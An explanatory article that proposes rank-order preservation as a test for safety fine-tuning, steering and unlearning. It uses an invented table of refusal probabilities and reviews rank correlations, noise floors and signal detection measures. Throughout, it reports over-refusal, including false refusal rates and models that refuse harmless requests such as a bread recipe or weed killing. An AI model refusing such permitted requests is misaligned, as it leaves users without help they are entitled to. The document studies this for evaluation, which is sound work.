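# Rank-order preservation as a test of behavioral interventions on AI models

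## What it means for an intervention to keep a model's ordering of cases

Rank-order preservation is a proposed test for changes that developers make to a language model's behavior. A model will nearly always supply a bread recipe and nearly always decline to explain how to build a bomb, and it sometimes refuses the many requests in between. Developers who want a safer model usually try to make it refuse harmful requests more often, and they judge the result by an average. The proposed test also checks whether the changed model ranks individual requests as it did before, so that it still treats a more serious request with more caution than a milder one.

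Models already have an ordering of cases that an intervention could disturb. In *ManagerBench* (2025), a set of scenarios in which avoiding harm conflicts with an operational goal, models avoided harm more often in the scenarios that people rated as more severe. Many models still did badly on the severe scenarios, so a model can order cases sensibly while being too incautious overall. An intervention can disturb either the ordering or the overall level of caution.

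### Three kinds of intervention

A behavioral intervention is a deliberate change to how a model behaves. One example is safety fine-tuning, which trains a model further on harmful requests paired with the responses developers want. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by its original training, and fine-tuning adjusts them using a much smaller set of examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 safety examples, and later on as many as 2,048, in which the response was a refusal statement, a rationale, or both. It compared the results by false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests a model turns down. Training on rationales alone gave the lowest rate at every dataset size.

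Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Developers commonly report its rate next to a figure for harmful requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tracks both through training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 also gives both. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused 0% of benign ones. An intervention's target rate is an average that developers want it to move. Sometimes they publish just one, as when OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Averages like these can move mainly because of results in one area. Fable 5.1's 94.67% was almost two percentage points below the figure for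 Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from illegal substances, one of 16 policy areas.

Steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as intermediate results when the model processes text, and leaves its weights unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. Researchers pick a concept, compute a steering vector that captures the concept's direction among the activations (for instance, by taking the difference between the activations for "Love" and for "Hate"), and add that vector at chosen layers while the model generates its response. Removing the vector restores the original behavior. The simplest version, which *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) used as a control condition, applies the same vector at the same strength to every item.

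*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) describes a common protocol for judging steering, which compares the average probability of the wanted answer with and without the steering vector. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of steering a model's moral judgments, is typical in reporting averages. It gives mean shifts for groups of 60 items, along with a rise in overall accuracy from 0.613 to 0.650. If the four groups make up the whole test set, that is a net gain of nine right answers out of 240. Eight of the nine come from one group, permissive judgments framed in terms of consequences, where accuracy rose from 0.183 to 0.317.

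Unlearning tries to remove something a model has learned, such as hazardous knowledge or an unwanted habit. It starts from a forget set, which is the material to remove, and often a second set of material to keep. It again changes the weights, this time to make the model less likely to reproduce the forget set. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) took 1,000 question-response pairs that displayed one unwanted behavior and ran 50 updates of 16 examples each on a model with about nine billion weights. After a further training stage, that behavior appeared in none of 100 responses from each of three versions of the model, while the wanted behavior appeared in 98 to 100.

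*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls for metrics that capture both forgetting and retention. Unlearning studies, too, usually report two summary figures. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), "forget quality" measures how closely the model's behavior on the forget set resembles that of a model that never trained on it. "Model utility" measures what the model should retain, using the harmonic mean of its scores on the retained material, questions about real authors, and world facts. A harmonic mean drops sharply if any one score collapses, so it reveals a collapse better than a plain average does, but it doesn't show results on individual questions.

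Such different techniques can be put to the same test because a tester can give the same cases to the model before and after any intervention. There is also some theoretical support for testing them together. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) treats both fine-tuning and steering as weight updates induced by a control signal.

### Six requests, one average

A case score measures how strongly a model tends towards a response on one case. For refusals, the natural choice is the probability of refusing, which a tester can estimate by sending the same request many times. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked this probability during the safety fine-tuning of a small model for three prompts: one toxic, one that only looked toxic, and one normal. The normal prompt's score reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) graded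 each response on a four-level scale of harm, which gives more detail than recording only whether the model refused.

Sorting the cases by their scores gives the model's ordering, or rank order. The table below shows an invented example. It lists six requests in order of seriousness, with the probability that a model refuses each one before and after three interventions.

| Request | Before | Stricter | Flattened | Reordered |
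|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| How to kill the weeds in a driveway | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Which cleaning products make poisonous gas if they mix | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| How to get into a neighbor's shed without the key | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| A message that tricks a colleague into giving up a password | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| How to build a bomb | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
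| **Mean** | **0.40** | **0.60** | **0.60** | **0.60** |

All three interventions raise the mean from about 0.40 to 0.60. A developer aiming for 0.60 would count all three as successes, and someone who knew only the mean could not tell which of the models it came from.

Users could tell the two models apart, because the stricter one refuses every kind of request more often, including the question about weeds, which it refuses about one time in three. That is annoying, and a test of ordering would not catch it, because the requests stay in the same order. But a person can still make sense of the pattern, because the model nearly always gives the bread recipe and almost never explains the password trick.

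Flattening shrinks the differences between case scores, so that the model treats unlike cases nearly alike. Here it reduces the distance between the mildest request and the most serious from 0.88 to 0.06. The flattened model refuses a user who wants to bake bread more often than not, and it answers someone who wants to build a bomb 37 times in 100. Yet each request still scores above the one before it, by 0.01 or 0.02, so a rank correlation (a number from -1 to 1 for how well two orderings agree) would be exactly 1. In practice nobody would notice that ordering, because a tester would have to send each request roughly 19,000 times to distinguish a gap of 0.01 from chance. A test based only on ranks would therefore pass the worst model of the three, so any serious report on the ordering has to include the size of the gaps.

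The reordered model handles the extreme cases correctly, supplying the recipe and refusing to help with the bomb, but it does worse on the cases in between. It refuses the gardener 85 times in 100 and is more willing than before to write the message that steals a password. Someone who tried only the extremes would miss these errors. A pair of cases is reordered when the intervention changes which one has the higher score, and this happened to five of the fifteen pairs here. A user might guess that the model now responds more to words like "kill" and "poisonous" than to what the person is asking for.

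The pair of averages that developers usually report, one for harmless requests and one for harmful ones, would only partly have caught these differences. If the first three requests are treated as harmless and the last three as harmful, the original model's average refusal rates are 0.14 for harmless requests and 0.67 for harmful ones. The stricter model's are 0.33 and 0.87, which sets it apart. But the flattened model's averages (0.58 and 0.62) are practically the same as the reordered model's (0.57 and 0.63), although the two models have quite different faults. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as better both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals is more informative than a single average, but it doesn't show whether the ranking within each group changed.

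The example is invented, but real models can also have the same average while behaving differently on individual cases. The clearest evidence comes from compression, which shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run and is not meant to change its behavior. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original and found 145 in which the two had exactly the same accuracy. In the median comparison among those 145, 7.2% of the items had switched between right and wrong.

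### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the criterion requires developers to report an intervention's effect on the ordering alongside the target rate, while the strong form requires them to reject an intervention that disturbs the ordering unless there is a good reason for the change.

Neither form is an established standard. The criterion is a proposal assembled from related research, and the closest existing use of its name means something different. *Where Paths Split* (2026), on steering moral judgments, uses "order preservation" to mean that a stronger setting of the steering control produces a stronger effect on the same prompt. Its method achieves an average rank correlation of 0.966 on a Llama model. Yet even if every prompt responds smoothly to the control, prompts that respond at different rates can change places in the ordering. Ostermann and colleagues list eight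 criteria for judging methods of adapting a model, from reliability to reversibility, but do not include the ordering of cases. The closest is specificity, which requires that a change not affect unrelated behaviors. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity further for steering, and *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* warns that aggregate metrics mask side effects. Both papers are concerned with damage outside the target behavior, but a reordering can happen entirely within it.

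The weak form has more precedent. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) traces the comparison of paired outcomes back to the statistician McNemar in 1947, and by 2021 researchers who updated models were counting "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that the accuracy gains from two model updates were the net result of many items improving and many others getting worse, and it recommends reporting the share of changed items alongside accuracy. This is very nearly the weak form, except that a count of flips includes a case only when its outcome changes between right and wrong. The stricter model in the example could produce many flips while keeping its ordering, and two harmful requests could swap places in the ordering without any flip if the model mostly refuses both.

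The weak form would also require little new method, although it does need repeated sampling. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) made 2,700 item-by-item comparisons across updates of commercial models, with 50 trials per item for each model, and found 457 reliable changes. It detected none of them when it kept only one trial per item. Some evaluations already produce the numbers the test needs. Pres and colleagues sort their test sentences by the likelihood the unmodified model assigns them and plot the steered model's likelihoods against that. This is most of an ordering test, but they then summarize the result as mean differences.

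The strong form requires more, starting with deciding how much reordering is too much. Some disagreement between rankings is normal even without an intervention. *SameFact* (2026) ranked 24 combinations of model and safety-relevant factor by how much the factor changed the model's response, once when the model gave a judgment and again through interfaces closer to taking an action. Between the judgment and the interface furthest from it, 32.61% of pairs disagreed in order (counting ties), although the two rankings correlated at 0.470.

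Setting the limit in advance has a precedent outside AI. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) tested whether a new prompt for reviews changed how well the ratings of computer games matched a ranking by critics. It set a margin of 0.05, so the change would count as harmless only if its 90% interval ruled out a larger fall in the rank correlation. A fall of that size corresponds to 1.7 fewer pairs of games in every 100 that the ratings and the critics' ranking put in the same order. The same reasoning applies directly to language models, because failing to detect a change in the ordering is weak evidence that the ordering survived, especially when the test is small.

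That study also compared ratings with critics' judgments, an outside standard, whereas the criterion as stated compares a model with the same model before the intervention. The phrase "without a good reason" matters because the original ordering may be wrong. If the original model had refused the question about weeds more often than the request for a password trick, a good intervention would have had to swap them, and a developer who applied the strong form mechanically would have rejected it.

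## Measuring whether the ordering survived

To find out whether an intervention preserved the ordering, a tester chooses a set of cases, scores them on both the original and the changed model, and compares the two rankings. A mistake at any of these steps can hide a real change in the ordering or suggest one that didn't happen.

### Choosing the cases

The cases need to cover the middle of the range as well as both ends. Suppose a tester picks 50 requests as mild as the bread recipe and 50 as serious as the bomb, and the intervention completely scrambles the order within each group. Every mild request still scores below every serious one, and these 2,500 pairs are just over half of the 4,950 in the set. The scrambled model would get about 0.5 on one standard rank correlation and 0.75 on another (both explained below), which a reader could easily mistake for decent agreement. A set of purely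 harmful requests would leave little ordering to measure, because a cautious model refuses nearly all of them nearly every time.

How closely the test cases resemble the model's training material also matters. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a small model that chooses between named options and counted how many of its choices changed. Rounding the weights to four bits changed 4.3% of choices on questions in the format of the training data, but 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Choices on the public questions changed at least as often in all 35 configurations they tried. Part of the difference is probably due to the model being close to guessing on those questions, since weak preferences change easily. Still, a tester who drew every case from the developers' training prompts could badly underestimate how much had changed.

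### Scoring each case

Many studies never produce a score that could rank their cases. Following common practice, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) took one response to each of 100 harmful prompts, had another language model label it as a refusal or as compliance, and reported the share of refusals. This is enough to check a target rate, but each prompt gets only a 0 or a 1, so the only ordering available puts every refused prompt above every answered one.

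Repeated sampling gives finer scores. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each word is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one kind of label. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds, probably because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and because the judge, the language model that labeled the responses, was inconsistent.

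Larsen recommends up to ten samples per prompt for finding the label a prompt gets most often. An ordering needs many more. Ten samples allow only eleven different scores, so most of the 876 prompts would have to share a score with many others.

Larsen's judge also had a third label, for partial answers, and how a tester counts these can change the ordering. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, while a request for harmful instructions drew 3, 9 and 8. The harmful request scores higher if only refusals count as caution (0.15 against 0.10), but the copyright request scores higher if partial answers count too (0.65 against 0.60). A gap of one response in 20 is well within chance, but the counting method would matter a great deal for an intervention that replaces refusals with partial answers.

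Searching responses for set phrases takes less compute than using a judge. The list in *GradShield* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, includes "I cannot" and "not willing to", but also "do not", so a bread recipe containing "do not open the oven" would count as a refusal. Errors like this affect some topics much more than others, so they can distort an ordering while barely changing the average.

A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the probability that a response will begin with a refusal, without sampling any responses. This score has no sampling error and is rarely exactly 0 or 1, but it covers only the opening words and can depend on the answer format the tester asks for. It is least suitable for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they respond. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) scored repeated responses from four such models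 for harmfulness. For the most variable model, scores for the same prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.230, which fell to 0.118 with the reasoning held fixed. Much of the decision therefore happened during the reasoning, after the point where a tester would usually take the probability score.

A judge can also rate each response on a scale. GradShield's runs from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (very harmful). Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) chose a scale of 0, 1 and 2 for *Eye of Judgement*, a benchmark for Russian-language models, because raters interpret three levels more consistently. They found it fine-grained enough to rank models by their average scores. A short scale is less suited to ranking individual cases, because even if responses spread evenly over three levels, about a third of all pairs tie.

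The wording of the judge's instructions can change its ratings substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions and had it assess the same responses from six models to 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The effect varied by type of request, with ratings for copyright requests moving by up to 39.6 percentage points and those for harassment not moving at all. Uneven shifts like these can change an ordering, whereas a judge that became equally strict about everything would do it little harm. So a tester has to use the same judge and the same instructions before and after the intervention. Even that may not be enough if the intervention changes how the model writes. Zhang cites earlier work in which small changes in style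 raised the rate at which judges missed harmful responses by as much as 0.24.

Finally, a tester can show the model two requests at a time, ask which calls for more caution, and score each request by how often the model picks it. When two options are close, the choice between them changes easily. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined models that choose the better of two responses, and found that rounding one of these models to four bits changed 6.37% of its choices, 96 for the better and 94 for the worse. Reordering the options can also change the answer, as it did 12% to 23% of the time in a study cited by Khan and Tiwari. Asking about each pair in both orders would help, but it doubles the number of questions, and 100 requests already make 4,950 pairs. The model's choice between two requests may also differ from what it does when it receives one of them alone, much as the rankings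 in *SameFact* shifted between judgment and action.

### Comparing the two rankings

Two rank correlations are in common use. For Spearman's rho, the tester replaces each score with its rank and takes the difference, d, between a case's rank before and its rank after. With n cases and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The original model in the six-request example ranks the requests from 1 to 6 in order of seriousness. The stricter and flattened models give them the same ranks, so every d is zero and rho is 1. The reordered model ranks them 1, 5, 4, 2, 3, 6. The differences, ignoring signs, are 0, 3, 1, 2, 2 and 0, their squares add to 18, and rho is 1 − 108/210, or 0.49. Half of the 18 comes from the question about weeds, which moved three places. Because rho squares the differences, one request that moves a long way can lower it sharply.

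Kendall's tau looks at pairs instead. Each pair of cases either keeps its order or reverses it, and

tau = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse) / (all pairs).

Six requests make 15 pairs, and the reordered model reverses five of them. The weeds question now scores above the poisonous gas question, the question about the neighbor's shed, and the password trick. The gas question now scores above the shed question and the password trick. Tau is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. The other two models again get 1.

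Tau is easier to interpret, because without ties the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2. Zhang compared the rankings of whole models that different judge instructions produced and found an average tau of 0.89, so about 5 or 6 pairs in every 100 were reversed. Tau also matches the criterion more directly, since the complaint about a bad intervention is usually that it puts two particular requests in the wrong order of seriousness. But six requests are far too few for a real test, because a random order would reach a tau of 0.33 or more nearly one time in four.

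### Why the spread needs its own number

Because the flattened model gets a perfect score on both coefficients, a tester also needs a measure of spread. Probabilities are a poor scale for this because they bunch up near 0 and 1. Raising the probability of refusing by just 0.018, from 0.98 to 0.998, cuts the number of answered requests by a factor of ten. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of answering. On that scale the original model runs from −3.9 for the recipe to 2.2 for the bomb, a range of 6.1. The range is also 6.1 for the stricter model, but 5.1 for the reordered one and 0.25 for the flattened one. With a larger set of cases, the standard deviation would be a better measure, since the range depends on only two of them.

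Plotting each case's new log-odds against its old ones and fitting a straight line can also help. The stricter model's line has a slope of 1.00, because the intervention raised every request's log-odds by a roughly similar amount, between 1.0 and 1.7. The flattened model's slope is 0.04. Khan and Tiwari did something similar with the gaps between their model's options, and found that compression mostly shifted the gaps by a fixed amount rather than shrinking them. The line fitted well when they rounded the weights, but often fitted badly when they deleted layers. A low slope alone doesn't show that a model was flattened, because reordering also lowers the slope (to 0.56 for the reordered model).

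With a realistic number of samples, flattening can also look like reordering. Near a refusal rate of 0.6, a score from 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.11, nearly twice the flattened model's entire range of 0.06. The bread recipe would appear to draw more refusals than the bomb in about 29% of such tests, and the two would tie in another 12%. Even if the tester knew the original scores exactly, tau would average about 0.15 instead of its true value of 1, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the intervention had scrambled the ordering.

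Measuring the spread would reveal the mistake, even though sampling error makes the spread look larger than it is. The flattened model's log-odds would appear to cover a range of about 1.2 instead of 0.25, which is still far below 6.1.

### Ties and scores stuck at 0 or 1

Suppose the tester records only whether each model is more likely to refuse a request or to answer it. The original model then refuses two requests, the password trick and the bomb. The stricter model refuses the four most serious. The reordered model also refuses four, but they are the weeds question, the poisonous gas question, the password trick and the bomb.

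When the tester compares either of these two models with the original, 4 of the 15 pairs keep their order, none reverses, and 11 tie in at least one of the rankings. The value of tau now depends on how the tester treats the ties. Tau-a divides by all 15 pairs and gives 0.27. Tau-b uses a smaller denominator to allow for ties and gives 0.50. A related coefficient, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, leaves out tied pairs and gives 1. A report that gives a value for tau without naming the version is therefore hard to interpret. None of the three coefficients distinguishes the stricter model from the reordered one, because the tester lost the information that separates them by reducing each score to a yes or a no. For the flattened model, which refuses all six, tau-b and gamma are undefined because both require dividing by zero.

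Repeated sampling reduces ties but does not eliminate them. When Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the harmful prompts got the same label all 20 times. If nearly all of those labels were refusals, about 46 of every 100 pairs of prompts would tie at the top of the scale. Prompts that tie there can still differ, because a prompt refused 20 times out of 20 could have a refusal probability as low as 0.86. An intervention that makes a model more cautious moves more prompts to the top of the scale, creating ties between prompts that the original model ranked differently.

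Scores of exactly 0 or 1 also have infinite log-odds. The usual fix is to add half a refusal and half an answer to every count, which gives 20 refusals out of 20 a log-odds of 3.7 but 100 out of 100 a log-odds of 5.3. The measured spread therefore depends partly on the number of samples, so the tester should use the same number before and after the intervention. A better solution is to include milder cases or, where possible, read the probabilities directly.

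### Counting changed answers

Researchers who compress models already compare individual answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmark tasks, accuracy differed from the original model's by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, which they called flips. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the flip figures by 20% to 40%.

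Dutta and colleagues suggest that the gains and losses nearly cancel because the model was less confident in its wrong answers to begin with. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama2-70B's most probable option led the runner-up by an average of 0.758 in probability when it was right and by 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, and enough of the wrong ones became correct to make up for the losses. The compressed versions of this model also did worse on open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated them about 5% lower than the original.

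*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* applies the same idea to prompts that a language model has rewritten to improve accuracy. It separates recoveries (wrong answers that become right) from regressions (right answers that become wrong) and defines churn as their sum. On 49 legal questions about hearsay, the number of correct answers changed by only one for each of two models, but 13 outcomes changed for one model and 17 for the other. Churn alone can also mislead. Two new prompts each had a churn of ten, but the one for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed ten items and broke none in a privacy test, while the one for GPT-4o-mini fixed six and broke four in a test of following instructions.

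The table below shows the measures for the six-request example. The last row counts the requests for which the model's more likely response changed.

| Measure | Stricter | Flattened | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Range in log-odds (original: 6.1) | 6.1 | 0.25 | 5.1 |
| Changed answers | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The stricter and reordered models each change two responses from answering to refusing. The stricter model keeps the ordering perfectly, but the reordered model reverses a third of the pairs.

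A count of changed answers mostly reflects cases where the model was already close to switching. *The Vulnerability Window* tested 30 combinations of model and rounding method. In every one, at least 88.9% of the changed choices came from comparisons where the original margin was less than twice the typical error that rounding introduced.

A count of changed answers can also miss flattening. *HiFA4* (2026), a study of 4-bit arithmetic on Huawei's Ascend chips, looked only at questions that the original model and two compressed versions all answered correctly, so no answers had flipped. The gap between first and second choices still shrank noticeably with the simpler of the two compression methods. In Khan and Tiwari's study, deleting six layers changed 0.9% of choices on familiar questions, but the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%.

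Compression and behavioral interventions also have different goals. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should imitate the original as closely as possible, so every flip counts against it. But a developer who trains a model to refuse more requests wants some of its answers to change, so the number of changed answers is neither good nor bad on its own.

### Average change and rank order in people

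Psychologists who follow people over many years have long distinguished mean-level change, which is whether people on average become, say, more agreeable, from rank-order stability, which is whether the most agreeable people at the start are still the most agreeable later. W. W. Norton's *PERSONALITY DEVELOPMENT*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of three children who score 20, 40 and 60 for agreeableness and, as young adults, 40, 60 and 80. Every score rose by 20 points, and the order stayed the same. For a language model, requests take the place of people in this comparison.

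*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 correlations between earlier and later scores from 152 studies. For scores taken 6.7 years apart, the average correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and leveled off at about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. Although these figures are called rank-order consistency, they usually come from ordinary correlations between scores, which also depend on the size of the gaps between people's scores.

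People's rank order on personality traits can stay fairly stable while average levels change a good deal. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) analyzed data on 166,971 people and found that average levels of the main personality traits changed over a lifetime about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem did, and often more. Their survey of public beliefs asked only about average change because they thought people were unlikely to think of change in terms of rank order.

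*An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, a study of Spanish adolescents, shows that a change in a trait's average reveals little about how well the ordering survived. Between the ages of 12 and 15, average conscientiousness fell sharply, from 82.10 to 70.52, while average neuroticism hardly changed. Yet the correlations between scores at the two ages were nearly the same for both traits, 0.45 and 0.42. The standard deviation for conscientiousness rose from 12.73 to 15.61, so the adolescents became less alike on that trait as the average fell. A tester also needs an average, a spread and a correlation to tell the stricter, flattened and reordered models apart.

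### The noise floor

Personality researchers also had to account for random measurement error. Replication Index's *the hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), a blog post about a 1984 study by James Conley, explains that this error lowers the correlation between two measurements and so makes people seem less stable than they are. With only one retest, researchers can't separate the error from real change.

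This is easier to fix with a language model than with people, because a tester can measure the same model twice with no intervention in between. The change between the two measurements is the noise floor, and it can be considerable. If a tester twice took 20 samples of each request from the unchanged model in the example, the two runs would order the questions on poisonous gas and the neighbor's shed differently more than a quarter of the time. If two runs on an unchanged model typically have a tau of 0.80, a tau of 0.78 after an intervention is no evidence of reordering.

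Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured the noise floor for changed answers, using 2,400 questions and two models that choose from fixed options. Restarting the server, switching software, or processing questions in larger batches changed between 0 and 0.92% of choices. Rounding to four bits changed 3.5% to 5.8%, well above the noise floor. The eight-bit result was less certain because, for both models, the milder of two methods changed barely more choices than the restart that changed the most.

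On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model changed 1,000 choices, compared with at most 156 observed without quantization. Of those, 436 went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right, so the number of correct answers fell by only six.

The floor is uncertain. When Blagojevich and Sunderland launched one compressed model three times with identical settings, two of the three pairs of launches differed on 22 choices and the other on 4. A tester who had repeated the measurement only once could have underestimated the floor by a factor of five. The floor also varied between models and between compressed versions of the same model, so a figure from one can't be used for another. A tester also has to measure a separate floor for the ordering, in tau and in spread, because these figures only count changed answers.

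Fine-tuning adds another source of chance, because training involves random choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the same harmless data five times, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one run's model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another's fulfilled 82%. The study measured the average, but the ordering could vary just as much. A developer who tests a single trained model can show that its ordering differs from the original's, but can't tell whether the training method or that particular run is responsible.

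It also helps to measure the changed model twice. If its two orderings agree with each other but not with the original's, the cases have changed places. If they disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with the original's, the gaps between cases are too small to rank with that number of samples, probably because the intervention flattened them.

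## Moving the threshold or losing the ability to tell cases apart

Many safety evaluations report only the average refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, so a tester has no case scores to rank. Signal detection theory uses those two rates to work out whether an intervention made the model more likely to refuse any request or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) traces the theory to psychophysics, where researchers developed it to study how people make decisions about uncertain perceptions.

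### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

The theory assumes that every case provides some evidence, and that an observer responds when the evidence passes a threshold. For refusals, the evidence is how harmful a request looks to the model. Harmful requests look worse on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. For example, a question about killing weeds can look worse than a politely worded request for help with a scam, so no threshold can sort every request correctly. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

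If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width, these rates are enough to calculate how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d' (pronounced "d prime"), measures discriminability as the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. The second, the criterion c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the model refuses on fairly little evidence.

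Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. The z values are 1.28 and −1.28, so d' is 2.56 and c is 0. After a developer trains the model to be safer, it refuses 96% of harmful requests. The threshold may have fallen by 0.5 with nothing else changing. In that case, both z values rise by 0.5, to 1.78 and −0.78, so H is 0.96 and FA is 0.22. The model refuses more than twice as many harmless requests as before, but d' is still 2.56.

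The model might instead refuse 96% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, which gives a d' of only 1.75. The hit rate is the same 96%, but this is a worse problem for the developer than the first case, where moving the threshold back would restore the original rates. Here, a threshold strict enough to bring false alarms back down to 10% would also lower the hit rate to 68%.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

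As the threshold falls, H and FA both rise from 0 to 1. The plot of H against FA at every threshold is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The original model and the one with the lower threshold lie on the same curve. The model that refuses half of all harmless requests lies on a lower curve. A model that can't tell the two kinds of request apart lies on the diagonal, where H equals FA.

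The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect separation. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. With two bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d'/√2), where Φ converts a z value back into a rate. A d' of 2.56 gives an AUC of about 0.97, and a d' of 1.75 gives about 0.89. A tester who has a score for each case can compute the AUC by counting pairs instead, without assuming bell curves.

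Counting pairs also shows why a pure threshold shift preserves the ordering. Suppose an intervention replaces every request's score s with f(s), where f is strictly increasing, so a higher score always gives a higher result. Every pair of requests then keeps its order, so Kendall's tau (the rank correlation based on pairs) is 1. The AUC stays the same too, because it depends only on which score in each pair is higher. Adding the same amount to every request's log-odds has this effect, and the stricter model in the six-request example comes close to doing that.

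An unchanged AUC, however, does not show that the ordering survived, because the AUC only compares harmful requests with harmless ones, never two requests from the same class. Suppose the first three requests in the example count as harmless and the last three as harmful, and a changed model has the original model's six scores in reverse order within each class. The changed model refuses the bread recipe 30% of the time and the question about poisonous gas 2% of the time. It refuses the question about the neighbor's shed 90% of the time and the request for a bomb 40% of the time. Every harmful request still scores above every harmless one, so the AUC is still 1. The average for each class is also unchanged, so H, FA, d' and c are too.

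| Model | H | FA | d' | c | AUC | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1 | – |
| Stricter | 0.87 | 0.33 | 1.54 | −0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| Flattened | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.10 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Reordered | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Reversed within each class | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.20 |

In this table, H and FA are the average refusal rates for the two classes, and the AUC is computed from the case scores. The last model reversed 6 of the 15 pairs, one more than the reordered model, but only tau detects this. The AUC detects the change in the reordered model because four of that model's five reversed pairs happen to consist of one harmless and one harmful request.

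The flattened model has a d' of almost zero but a perfect AUC. Its d' is low because d' here measures how much the model's actual responses differ between the classes, and they barely differ. AUC treats a gap of 0.02 the same as a gap of 0.88, so, like a rank correlation, it is unaffected by the flattening. d' can reveal a fault in both the flattened and the reordered model, but it doesn't distinguish one fault from the other.

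In a test set of 50 harmless and 50 harmful requests, the AUC leaves out 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs. A tester who has graded the harmful requests by severity can include some of these pairs by calculating another AUC for a second split, for example between moderately and extremely harmful requests.

### Curves of different widths

Calculating d' from a single pair of rates requires the two bell curves to have the same width. A tester who has a score for each case can check this by plotting z(H) against z(FA) at many thresholds. Equal widths give a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli did this for three fairly small models answering factual questions, treating correct answers as the signal and the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, and was sometimes close to 0.5.

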